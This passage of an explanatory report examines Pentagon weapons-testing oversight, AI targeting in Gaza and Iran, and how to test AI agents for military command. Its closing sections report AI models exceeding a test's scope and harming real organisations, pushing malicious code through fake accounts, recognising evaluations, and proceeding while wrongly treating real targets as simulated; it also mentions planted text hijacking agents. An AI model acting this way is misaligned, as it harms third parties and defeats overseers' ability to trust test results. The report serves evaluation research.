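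The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm. A smaller office will probably document fewer faults even if the weapons have just as many, and a fault can take years to appear in service.

### The missing annual reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Access now requires a card that the Pentagon issues to military personnel, officials and some contractors. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story, says that Amy Henninger, the office's director, gave the order. The law stops the Secretary from editing the director's report before Congress sees it, but it offers less protection when the director restricts access.

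A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is plausible, because an AI model could find every comment on one radar across 25 reports in minutes, while an analyst might need weeks.

Removing the links to the old reports could do little to protect the information in them, because foreign intelligence services had had years to download them. POGO found on 17 August that many of the files were still on the Pentagon's site for anyone who knew the address, and it published its own archive. Withholding future reports might work better, but it would also hide new faults from voters and from most of the experts who might question a weapon.

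It may also be illegal. Section 139 requires the director to give Congress a version of the annual report that is unclassified and free of other controls on its distribution. Congress extended this rule in 2022 to reports marked "controlled unclassified", a label for information that is sensitive but not secret. Section 139 doesn't mention the public, but POGO points to another law that requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website.

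The office has kept its reports off the website before. Tom Christie, who directed the office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking at the time was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Reporters and the public could still get a printed copy, and Christie later favoured putting the reports back online.

POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon also blocked publication of GAO's annual review of the F-35, on the grounds that the whole review was controlled unclassified information. It had not done this in two decades of such reviews.

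### How Congress responded

Members of both parties objected to the cuts. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain them and said that the need for independent operational testing was increasing (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). Ken Calvert, the Republican who chaired its defence subcommittee, called the decision "surprising".

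Congress then strengthened the law. Since December 2025, the Secretary has had to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Congress also explicitly authorised the director to hire government-funded research centres such as IDA, and told the Secretary to provide the funds. These changes would make it harder to justify another sudden end to the contractors' work, but the Secretary still decides, at least initially, how much money the office needs.

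In early 2026 House and Senate negotiators agreed on $336 million for Pentagon test activities, including the office, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. Capaccio reports in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* that they also told Hegseth, in a statement that was not legally binding, to explain within two months of the bill becoming law how the Pentagon would meet its independent testing requirements.

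After the annual reports disappeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth on 12 August, asking him to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts. They also asked who had calculated the $300 million saving, and whether the services or weapon manufacturers had helped decide which programmes left the oversight list. The last question concerns capture, because a service that could remove its own weapon from the list could avoid the office's oversight.

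The annual defence bill for 2027 could change who tests AI weapons. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Senate version would make the commander of a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems the main operational test authority for those systems, if the Pentagon sets up the command. The same officer would then be responsible for both using and testing such weapons. POGO (2026) reported in September that the House had passed its bill by 216 votes to 212, the Senate had failed to bring its own to the floor, and the two chambers were about to negotiate a final text.

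### What a memo could change

Hegseth's memo left intact the director's legal powers, which only an act of Congress could remove. The director could still refuse a test plan, demand data and report directly to Congress, and most major weapons could not enter full production without the director's report.

A memo was enough to remove most of the people who did the test office's work, the executives who gave it standing with the military services, and the contractors who ran its data archive. Before the cuts, Section 139 already required the director to have "sufficient professional staff", but it gave no number. The office could also drop programmes from the oversight list and take down the links to its reports. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the director needs more control over staffing, whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes,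 and whether the government should keep its own archive of test data.

For much new software, Congress removed the director's strongest power. Section 218 of the December 2025 defence act, which PolicyRisk reproduces in its notes to Section 4171, created a separate testing route for any programme the Secretary designates, and for software and related hardware programmes that started on or after 18 December 2025. These programmes don't need the usual initial operational test, and the director may not insist on approving their test plans in advance. AI targeting software that the Pentagon buys under a new programme could easily fall into this category.

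Section 218 addresses some of the critics' best arguments. Testers collect data throughout a programme's life, and the plan can change as they learn. The government owns all the raw data, and the director has unrestricted access to it for programmes on the oversight list. For software that changes every week, this could reveal more than a single large test at the end would.

But each service's own test organisation designs the tests, and the director can only comment on them. As with the Bradley, the director can't learn from the results what a service chose not to test. If a service had tried a targeting model only on empty roads, the director couldn't tell from its files how the model behaved in traffic, and couldn't make the service find out before using it.

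## Targeting software checked by the forces that use it, in Gaza and Iran

Congress has exempted much of the Pentagon's new software from the usual initial operational test. A panel of senior Pentagon officials reviews some autonomous weapons, but usually not targeting software, because a person approves each strike. That person may then be the main safeguard against the software's mistakes.

The Israeli army reportedly relied on targeting software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza for attack. In 2026 US forces used the Maven Smart System to plan thousands of strikes on Iran. Each force judged for itself whether its software was good enough. Much of the public evidence comes from anonymous officers and officials, and some of it conflicts.

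### How the Israeli army checked Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, draws on accounts from Israeli intelligence officers. They described software called Lavender that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as potential bombing targets. +972 reported that the army depended on the software almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that the software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

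According to Abraham, officers checked a few hundred of Lavender's results and found that about 90% were correct. The army then gave its officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists.

The army denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that software supplied information and people made the decisions. They disagree about how much checking those people did, and the army's records of it would be the best evidence.

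### What 90% means on a list of 37,000

Suppose the officers drew 300 names at random from the list and judged 270 of them correct. The standard error, which measures how far a sample's result typically strays from the true value, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The 95% range runs about two standard errors either way, from roughly 87% to 93%. On a list of 37,000 people, that means about 2,400 to 5,000 errors, with a best estimate of 3,700.

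| Names checked, with 90% correct | 95% range for accuracy | Errors on a list of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% to 96% | 1,500 to 5,900 |
| 300 | 87% to 93% | 2,400 to 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 3,000 to 4,400 |
| 3,000 | 89% to 91% | 3,300 to 4,100 |

A bigger sample would have given the army a more precise estimate of the number of errors, but it would not have removed any. If the sample was random and the officers judged it correctly, a few hundred names were enough to show that the list contained thousands of mistakes. The army accepted that risk when it decided to use the list anyway.

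The estimate counts names wrongly put on the list. It does not measure deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone listed, and an attack on one person could kill many others. The Conversation describes +972's account of another system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when people marked by Lavender returned home, often to their families. An officer checking Lavender's accuracy would count a correctly identified militant as a success even if he was in a building full of children.

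### What the sample left out

An officer can mark a name "correct" only by comparing it with other evidence. If that evidence comes from the same phone records and informants that the software used, the software and the evidence can agree while both are wrong, as the Mark 14 torpedo and its depth recorder did. Suppose only 240 of the 300 people were militants. If the checkers' evidence wrongly confirmed half of the other 60, they would report 270 correct results, or 90%. The true accuracy would be 80%, and the full list would contain 7,400 errors instead of the 3,700 implied by the check.

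The result also depends on who counts as a combatant. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting Israel, so it also employed clerks and police officers. A checker who asks whether someone has links to Hamas will approve more names than one who asks whether that person belongs to its armed wing. It can also be hard to decide whether someone who carried messages for the armed wing two years ago counts as a member. Two honest officers could score the same file differently, so the army needed a written definition before the check began.

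The sample can also become out of date. Software of this kind typically gives each person a score, and its users choose how high the score must be for a name to go on the list. Suppose a high threshold marks 10,000 people with 95% accuracy. The army then lowers the threshold to get more targets, which adds 27,000 people, only 70% of them correctly. The combined list has 8,600 errors and is 77% accurate, but the estimate from a sample taken before the change would still be 95%.

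The people on the list can also change, even if the software stays the same. Families flee and share homes, and phones pass from one person to another. A sample from the second week of a war is therefore weak evidence about the tenth, so the army would have to keep drawing new samples.

### Twenty seconds for each person

The army did not require a thorough check of why the software had chosen someone or of the raw intelligence. Careful checks by an officer might have caught the software's mistakes before a strike, even if it made thousands. Longreads (2024) quotes one officer as saying that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". The officer normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

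Checking that a target is a man can catch only cases where the software has marked a woman. It can't identify a civilian man who shares a militant's name or has a militant's old phone. If almost everyone on the list is male, a 20-second check of this kind will barely lower the error rate.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five weeks of ordinary shifts. If each name took an hour, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would need 46 days. An army of Israel's size could have found 100 analysts, so a serious review was possible, but it would have slowed the bombing.

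Outsiders cannot question the people who gave these accounts, and practice may have varied between units. If the army's denial is accurate, analysts did far more than the accounts describe. But a rule requiring an independent examination does not show that one took place, and the officers complained mainly about what happened in practice.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, does more than propose targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Its computer vision software detects objects in images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that a user can also choose what to attack with, order the strike and watch its effects.

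The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the end of the 38-day air campaign, US forces had carried out about 13,000 strikes.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each target may have been reviewed for longer, because many people can review targets at the same time and planners prepare some targets long before a war. A hundred reviewers who each worked 12 hours could have spent 72 minutes on every target. The pace of the strikes alone therefore can't show that the review was careless. That would take records of who looked at each target, when, and with what information.

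It is also unclear how many of the 13,000 targets came from AI. A speaker at a CFR event said that US forces had conducted over 13,000 strikes "with AI assistance", but that could mean finding a missile launcher in a photograph, ranking a list that people wrote, or working out which aircraft had enough fuel. The Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic's language model, was already the subject of a contract dispute, and sources disagree about the model's role in targeting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the military used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that Claude does not directly create targets.

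### What the Pentagon knew about Maven's accuracy

The clearest public figures on Maven's accuracy date from two years before the war. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%.

Those figures are a poor guide to the software of 2026, because computer vision has improved and Maven has changed. They also cover only one of its tasks, recognising objects in images. A system that recognises every truck may still rely on an outdated database that shows a barracks where there is now a clinic. But the figures show that the Pentagon had measured its software against people under more than one set of conditions, and it could have published a newer comparison.

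In May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that the Iran campaign was validating the department's approach "in real time" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He reported that the number of users had quadrupled, daily AI data consumption had grown eightfold, and more than 13,000 targets had been struck. "The question now is not whether it works," he wrote, but how to extend it to more than three million users.

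These numbers all measure use or speed, not how often Maven identified the wrong object, how often a reviewer rejected a target, or how many strikes hit something they should not have. Stanley's office supplies Maven to the forces, so he was judging a product he was responsible for spreading. His statement contains good evidence that commanders found Maven useful, since people under pressure seldom quadruple their use of a tool that hinders them. But as with the Predator drone, commanders' enthusiasm is much better evidence about speed and convenience than about harm to people they cannot see.

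The Pentagon had made it easier to skip tests. Kane and Chaudhry report that its AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not set by law. The strategy also required the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. Neither fact shows that the board waived a test for Maven. Stanley wrote in May that the Pentagon was still turning Maven into a department-wide "program of record", a formal programme with its own budget. By then, US forces had used Maven throughout the air campaign.

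NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* found that the leaders of the House committee responsible for the armed forces did not know how the military was using AI against Iran, so Congress was poorly placed to ask about any of this.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT.

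The Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found the United States at fault, according to Oman Observer. KEYT reports that investigators sent their findings in April to Central Command, which ran the campaign. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes how members of Congress called for publication in July. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

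A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council published its own report in September. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators thought US forces had acted recklessly. The White House and State Department rejected the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

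If the mission is right about the point of impact, the missile worked, and someone who tested only its guidance would have recorded an accurate hit. The failure happened earlier, when the building became a target and nobody took it off the target list.

The most widely reported explanation is that the intelligence was outdated. KEYT's sources said the military had believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that a fair amount of public information showed a school there, and that satellite images revealed new walls and a separate entrance. Anyone who compared old and new images could have seen the change. A reviewer with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

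Oman Observer explains that when the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on a target is old, intelligence officers are expected to update and verify it with help from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. But Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency. When the war made naval targets urgent, planners needed files that analysts had had less reason to keep current.

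### What part AI played at Minab

The public evidence doesn't show whether AI proposed the school as a target, moved it up a list, or only displayed an entry that people had written years earlier. Semafor's sources blamed humans. O'Connor says several news reports, citing US officials, attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Officials who worked on the inquiry told reporters in March that they had examined whether AI models or other software caused the mistake, but the Pentagon has not published the answer.

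A better test would depend on what the AI did. If it picked the site by matching patterns in old data, testers could have caught the problem by giving it files with known changes, such as a barracks converted into a hospital. If it only ranked targets, they would have needed to check whether it moved doubtful sites up the list because they were easy to hit or fitted the commander's priorities. If it merely displayed an old entry, measuring its accuracy would not have exposed the danger, and testers would have had to examine the whole process, including the age of the data and the habits of the staff.

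The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report on the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Three sources said that the platform contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency". If so, building warnings into the software was not enough to make staff act on them. The sources' account also complicates the usual story about people trusting machines too much, because it describes staff who trusted the target and disregarded, or even distrusted, the software's warnings about it.

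People also make such mistakes without AI. O'Connor compares Minab with the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, an American warship, which killed 290 people. Investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up these errors if it simply copies the way the military already works.

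Faster work can also spread one fault across many targets. Suppose 1% of the entries in a target database are out of date in a way that matters. A staff that prepares 20 targets a day will use one such entry about every five days, and may learn from the first. If it instead strikes 13,000 targets in 38 days, it will use about 130 such entries, possibly before anyone has investigated the first.

### The case for a human check

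Armed forces argue that trained people with access to other intelligence catch the software's errors. The 2024 figures give this some support, because human analysts identified objects much more accurately than Maven. People can also notice things nobody thought to put in the software, such as a playground painted on a courtyard. Stanley says Maven's engineers worked alongside its users to build tools that "amplify human judgment". Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS he was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes.

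AI could even improve the human check. Stanley recalls that analysts used to spend 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Someone that tired will miss some of them. If software watches the video, the analyst can use the saved time to examine the few objects that matter. This works as long as the commander doesn't use all of that time to strike more targets.

How much a reviewer helps depends heavily on how he works. Suppose software that is right 60% of the time makes 1,000 identifications, 600 correct and 400 wrong, and a person who examines an identification independently judges it correctly 84% of the time. These rates are the 2024 figures, used only for illustration because identifying objects from scratch is a slightly different job from reviewing the software's identifications.

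| What the reviewer does | Wrong identifications approved | Correct identifications rejected | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 400 | 0 | 40% |
| Examines half and approves the rest | 232 | 48 | 30% |
| Examines everything | 64 | 96 | 11% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 600 | None approved |

A human is in the loop in all four rows, so a rule that only requires human approval would not distinguish between them, even though the reviewer in the first row adds nothing and the one in the last row makes the software useless.

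The third row is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Fog and camouflage hamper both the person and the software. And if the reviewer sees only the information that the software displays, he may have no basis for disagreeing with it. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had this problem, and anyone at Minab who checked the target against an old file might have had it too.

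### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Kane and Chaudhry say it is well documented in research on people who work with machines. They think language models may make it worse, because their articulate recommendations, with precise coordinates and ranked targets, look like the work of a careful colleague. Just Security adds that people may lose the skill to judge for themselves, particularly when they are working fast and under pressure. It reports that Israeli operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

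More accurate software can make this problem harder to avoid. A reviewer who handles 50 targets a day from software that is 90% accurate will see about five errors a day and has good reason to stay alert. If the software is 99.9% accurate, he will see about one error every 20 days. After a month of approving good targets, he comes to regard checking as a waste of time, because it usually finds no error.

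Too little trust is also dangerous. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and bypass it in the field. This weakens the Pentagon's case for speed, because a model that arrives within 30 days saves no time if the troops won't use it. A reviewer who has seen many false alarms may also dismiss a real warning that would have prevented a disaster. That might explain the ignored alerts in the CNN account, although CNN's sources gave expediency as the reason.

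Training can help only if it teaches users when the software fails. Knowing that Maven is 60% accurate overall is not much use to an analyst looking at one image. If he knows that it is right less than 30% of the time in poor visibility, he knows when to look again. Testers therefore have to produce detailed results before trainers can teach anyone how far to trust the system.

### Testing the reviewer

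If an armed force relies on a person to catch the software's errors, that person is part of the system and needs testing too. A test team could run a rehearsal with realistic targets and secretly add some that it knows are wrong, such as a school on the site of a former barracks. The reviewers would work at the speed and with the information they would have in a war. The team would then count how many of the wrong targets the reviewers approved.

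If the reviewers caught all 60 planted targets, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 5%. If they missed 15, the estimate would be 25%, with a 95% range of roughly 15% to 38%. In a campaign with 130 bad targets among 13,000, reviewers would approve six or seven of the bad targets at a 5% miss rate and more than 30 at a 25% miss rate.

The team would have to hide the false targets it plants among many good ones, because reviewers who expect half the list to be false will check much more carefully than they would in a war. It should also plant good targets that look suspicious, to see whether reviewers reject them too readily. It would need to repeat the exercise after a major software update, since a change in how the screen displays a target may affect the reviewer as much as a change in the model.

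A rehearsal can include only the errors that its designers think of, so the force also needs to investigate what its strikes hit. Lewis thinks this matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision: "it's about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards." He says militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. A targeting system could, for example, record what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. Investigators could then compare approvals that went wrong with those that did not.

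Some in Congress want to strengthen the human check by law. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a September hearing said human approval might not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions. A bipartisan bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would go beyond human approval by requiring commanders, for five years after it became law, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that did not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt, which is sensible because crews have so little time to stop a missile.

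The requirement would help against an AI that misreads an image or invents a connection between two people. It might not have saved the school at Minab. A file that a human analyst wrote years ago counts as a source that doesn't use AI, and a commander who checked the target against it would have found a match. The law would also have to require that the second source be recent and that the AI not have drawn on it.

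## Testing AI agents for military command

A law requiring commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI would work only if they could identify such a source. That will become harder as AI gathers and combines more of the intelligence. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

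An AI agent works through a task in many steps, usually with a language model choosing each one. It decides which databases to search and which tools to use, keeps notes from one session to the next, and may give parts of the job to other agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August 2026, examines how confident testers can justifiably be in such a system. Its six researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified eight assumptions that those practices make about the system under test and that hold less well for agents.

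### What ordinary tests take for granted

Testers can't try every situation, so they sort situations into classes and sample from each. Suppose an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It then proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers following a conventional plan could put both proposals in the class "reassigns a unit" and examine only the harmless one.

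Testers also expect to control what goes into the system, but an agent picks its own sources. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of the surrounding sea and decides which ships and aircraft to ask for data. If it consults different sensors in bad weather and the picture gets worse, testers may not be able to separate the effects of the weather and the agent's choices. An enemy can also plant text in a document the agent reads, and the agent may mistake that text for an instruction.

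Repeated trials are informative if the system behaves consistently. With an agent, each step affects the next, so small differences grow. If every step has a 99% chance of being right and one mistake spoils the result, a 50-step task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99^50). This is an illustration, since real agents sometimes recover from mistakes, but it shows why good results on single steps are weak evidence of success on whole tasks. Two headquarters could give the same agent the same problem and get different plans, even if neither staff made an error.

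An agent's memory can change its behaviour while its software version stays the same. Test results are supposed to hold in the field until someone changes the software, so nothing prompts a new test. An officer who takes over a naval watch inherits the agent's memory, in which earlier guesses are mixed with observations. The agent's aims can also shift. If it reorders a commander's priorities, it may be responding correctly to new intelligence or misreading what the commander wanted, and its output can be the same in either case.

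Finally, engineers normally test parts separately and then check how they fit together. Three agents might plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance competently but assume different troop positions. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two models, though each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. If the combination had only given the attacker two separate chances, the rate would have been under 6%.

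An agent's test results can all be true and still not support a decision to field it, because the agent in the field may no longer resemble the one tested. This differs from the Nimrod's safety case, which failed because its evidence was false. The researchers inferred most of these problems from how agents and test methods work, without testing a military agent, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of them.

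### The Pentagon's manual and guidebook

The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 sets out how operational testers should examine AI. It distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune it with the second. They share the third with the testers so that both measure the model in the same way. Testers keep the fourth to themselves. This last set must share no examples with the other three, include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. It should also grow over time.

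The manual tells testers to examine the model as part of the whole system, including the people who use it. Testers must consider whether compressing a model to fit different hardware changes its behavior, and measure how often the system performs unintended tasks. Testing must keep pace with the model's development and continue after troops receive it.

The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 is for government teams that test autonomous systems during development. It recommends runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism keeps a system within safe limits during operation, and task-based certification, which approves a system for particular tasks, much as a pilot qualifies separately for night flying. It also recommends adversarial testing, continued testing after acceptance, and assurance cases, which resemble the Nimrod's safety case.

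Agent Network may be outside the scope of both documents. The manual, as issued, excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. The guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", though such aids can influence which building a missile hits. If Agent Network's agents run on language models and only advise commanders, neither document was written for them, although testers can borrow methods from both.

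The Pentagon's rules for buying software leave related gaps. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed two hypothetical programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning stage of the main buying route. The rules gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it, and handling a decline in performance. Separate guidance filled some of the gaps, but each programme office had to work out how to apply it.

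### How much confidence each method supports

The August 2026 paper concludes that current methods can't support a broad claim that an agent system is reliable. If the methods mature, they may support narrower claims.

| Method | Claim it can support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the agent to a stated role and conditions | The tests sampled the uses that the force declared | A battlefield is hard to describe in advance, and the enemy will try to create unexpected conditions |
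| Reviewing every step of a run | An acceptable answer does not hide a dangerous action | Experts must label large numbers of steps |
| Using another AI model as a judge | Certain runs deserve closer human attention | Rewording the judge's instructions can change its verdicts |
| Blocking forbidden actions automatically | The agent cannot take a specified action without authorisation | Precise rules cannot capture everything a commander wants |
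| Repeating a task from the same starting point | The agent's results vary within a known range | The range may change as its memory grows |
| Monitoring the agent in service | Its behaviour has moved away from its usual pattern | If the monitor keeps updating what counts as usual, it can miss a slow decline |
| Planting errors in messages between agents | Certain kinds of error spread or die out | Testers can plant only errors they have thought of |

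Blocking rules give the strongest protection because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. A rule can prevent an agent from sending an order that no officer has approved. Rules are much less useful against bad advice, since proposing a poor plan is not a forbidden action.

Repeated testing is more practical for software than for missiles, but measuring an agent's reliability still takes many runs. If an agent produces a sound plan in 24 of 30 runs of one scenario, its observed success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% after an update, testers would need about 290 runs of each version in that scenario. A computer might complete the runs overnight, but someone would then have to judge 580 plans.

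An AI judge could do this quickly, but the paper cites research in which changing only an agent's written reasoning, not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. The researchers consider AI judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certification.

### Results that expire

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced models before release. In July 2026, an incident during one of its cybersecurity tests involved Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI and Anthropic published their investigations on 23 October. Less than three weeks later, outsiders were discussing the safety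 report for Mythos 5.2.

The investigations were still useful, because a fault in one model is a good reason to look for it in the next, but they could not establish whether the next model had it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test.

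Suppose a supplier releases a model every eight weeks and a proper test takes six. A force that adopts each model immediately will be using an untested one three quarters of the time. If it waits for the test, its model will always be tested but will be between six and 14 weeks old. That would be acceptable for many military jobs, although the Pentagon's 30-day rule for deploying new models discourages waiting.

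Keeping an old model also doesn't keep an agent's behaviour fixed, because its memory keeps changing. The force could erase the memory regularly, but much of the agent's value to a headquarters comes from remembering what happened yesterday. One alternative in the August 2026 paper is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified and periodically give it some of the live inputs the working agent receives. If their outputs begin to differ, the copy provides a fixed point for comparison.

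### What outside testers may not see

The Pentagon's manual assumes that testers can learn what data went into a model. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers may not want to reveal this, or may let outsiders use the model but not inspect its internal workings. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers, argues that outside evaluators need to inspect those workings if a model can recognise a test and behave deceptively. They could then look for signs of recognition that the model doesn't put into words, or suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes.

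Even a willing and competent reviewer can have limited access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's own report. The reviewers worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future. Unlike QinetiQ's staff, they read what they received, but they could not check it against the underlying data.

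Developers can run searches that outsiders cannot, but preparing evidence for outside review can expose gaps in those searches. In 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 records, which found three incidents but missed a relevant set of records. Staff discovered the omission while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation, and the missing records contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records, used its Claude model to review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases as serious.

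### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a torpedo, a language model may notice that a test scenario looks artificial and act differently. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage on Apollo Research's testing from the safety report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received two early versions and found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

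On 2 December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

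The 96% of runs in which the model considered whether it was being tested can still be useful, because a model can consider the possibility and reject it, or behave the same either way. But testers have little to compare them with, since the model would not have considered it in only 20 of 500 runs. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 20, the formula for clean trials would allow a failure rate of up to 14% when it isn't thinking about tests.

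Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the company's audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The model will look better than it is if it becomes more careful during tests, but may look worse if it takes risks because it thinks nothing is real.

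A military exercise contains many clues that it isn't real, such as invented units and unusually tidy data. An agent that recognised them might ask for confirmation before recommending a strike in the exercise, then stop asking in a war. It could also mistake a real war for an exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the real people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that its actions would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

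Better tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test settings that none of the models examined could reliably distinguish from real use. The armed forces could go further by running an agent on live intelligence and sending its advice only to testers. The data would then contain no invented units, although an agent might eventually notice that nobody followed its advice. Newer models may recognise settings that fooled older ones, so testers would have to keep checking for this.

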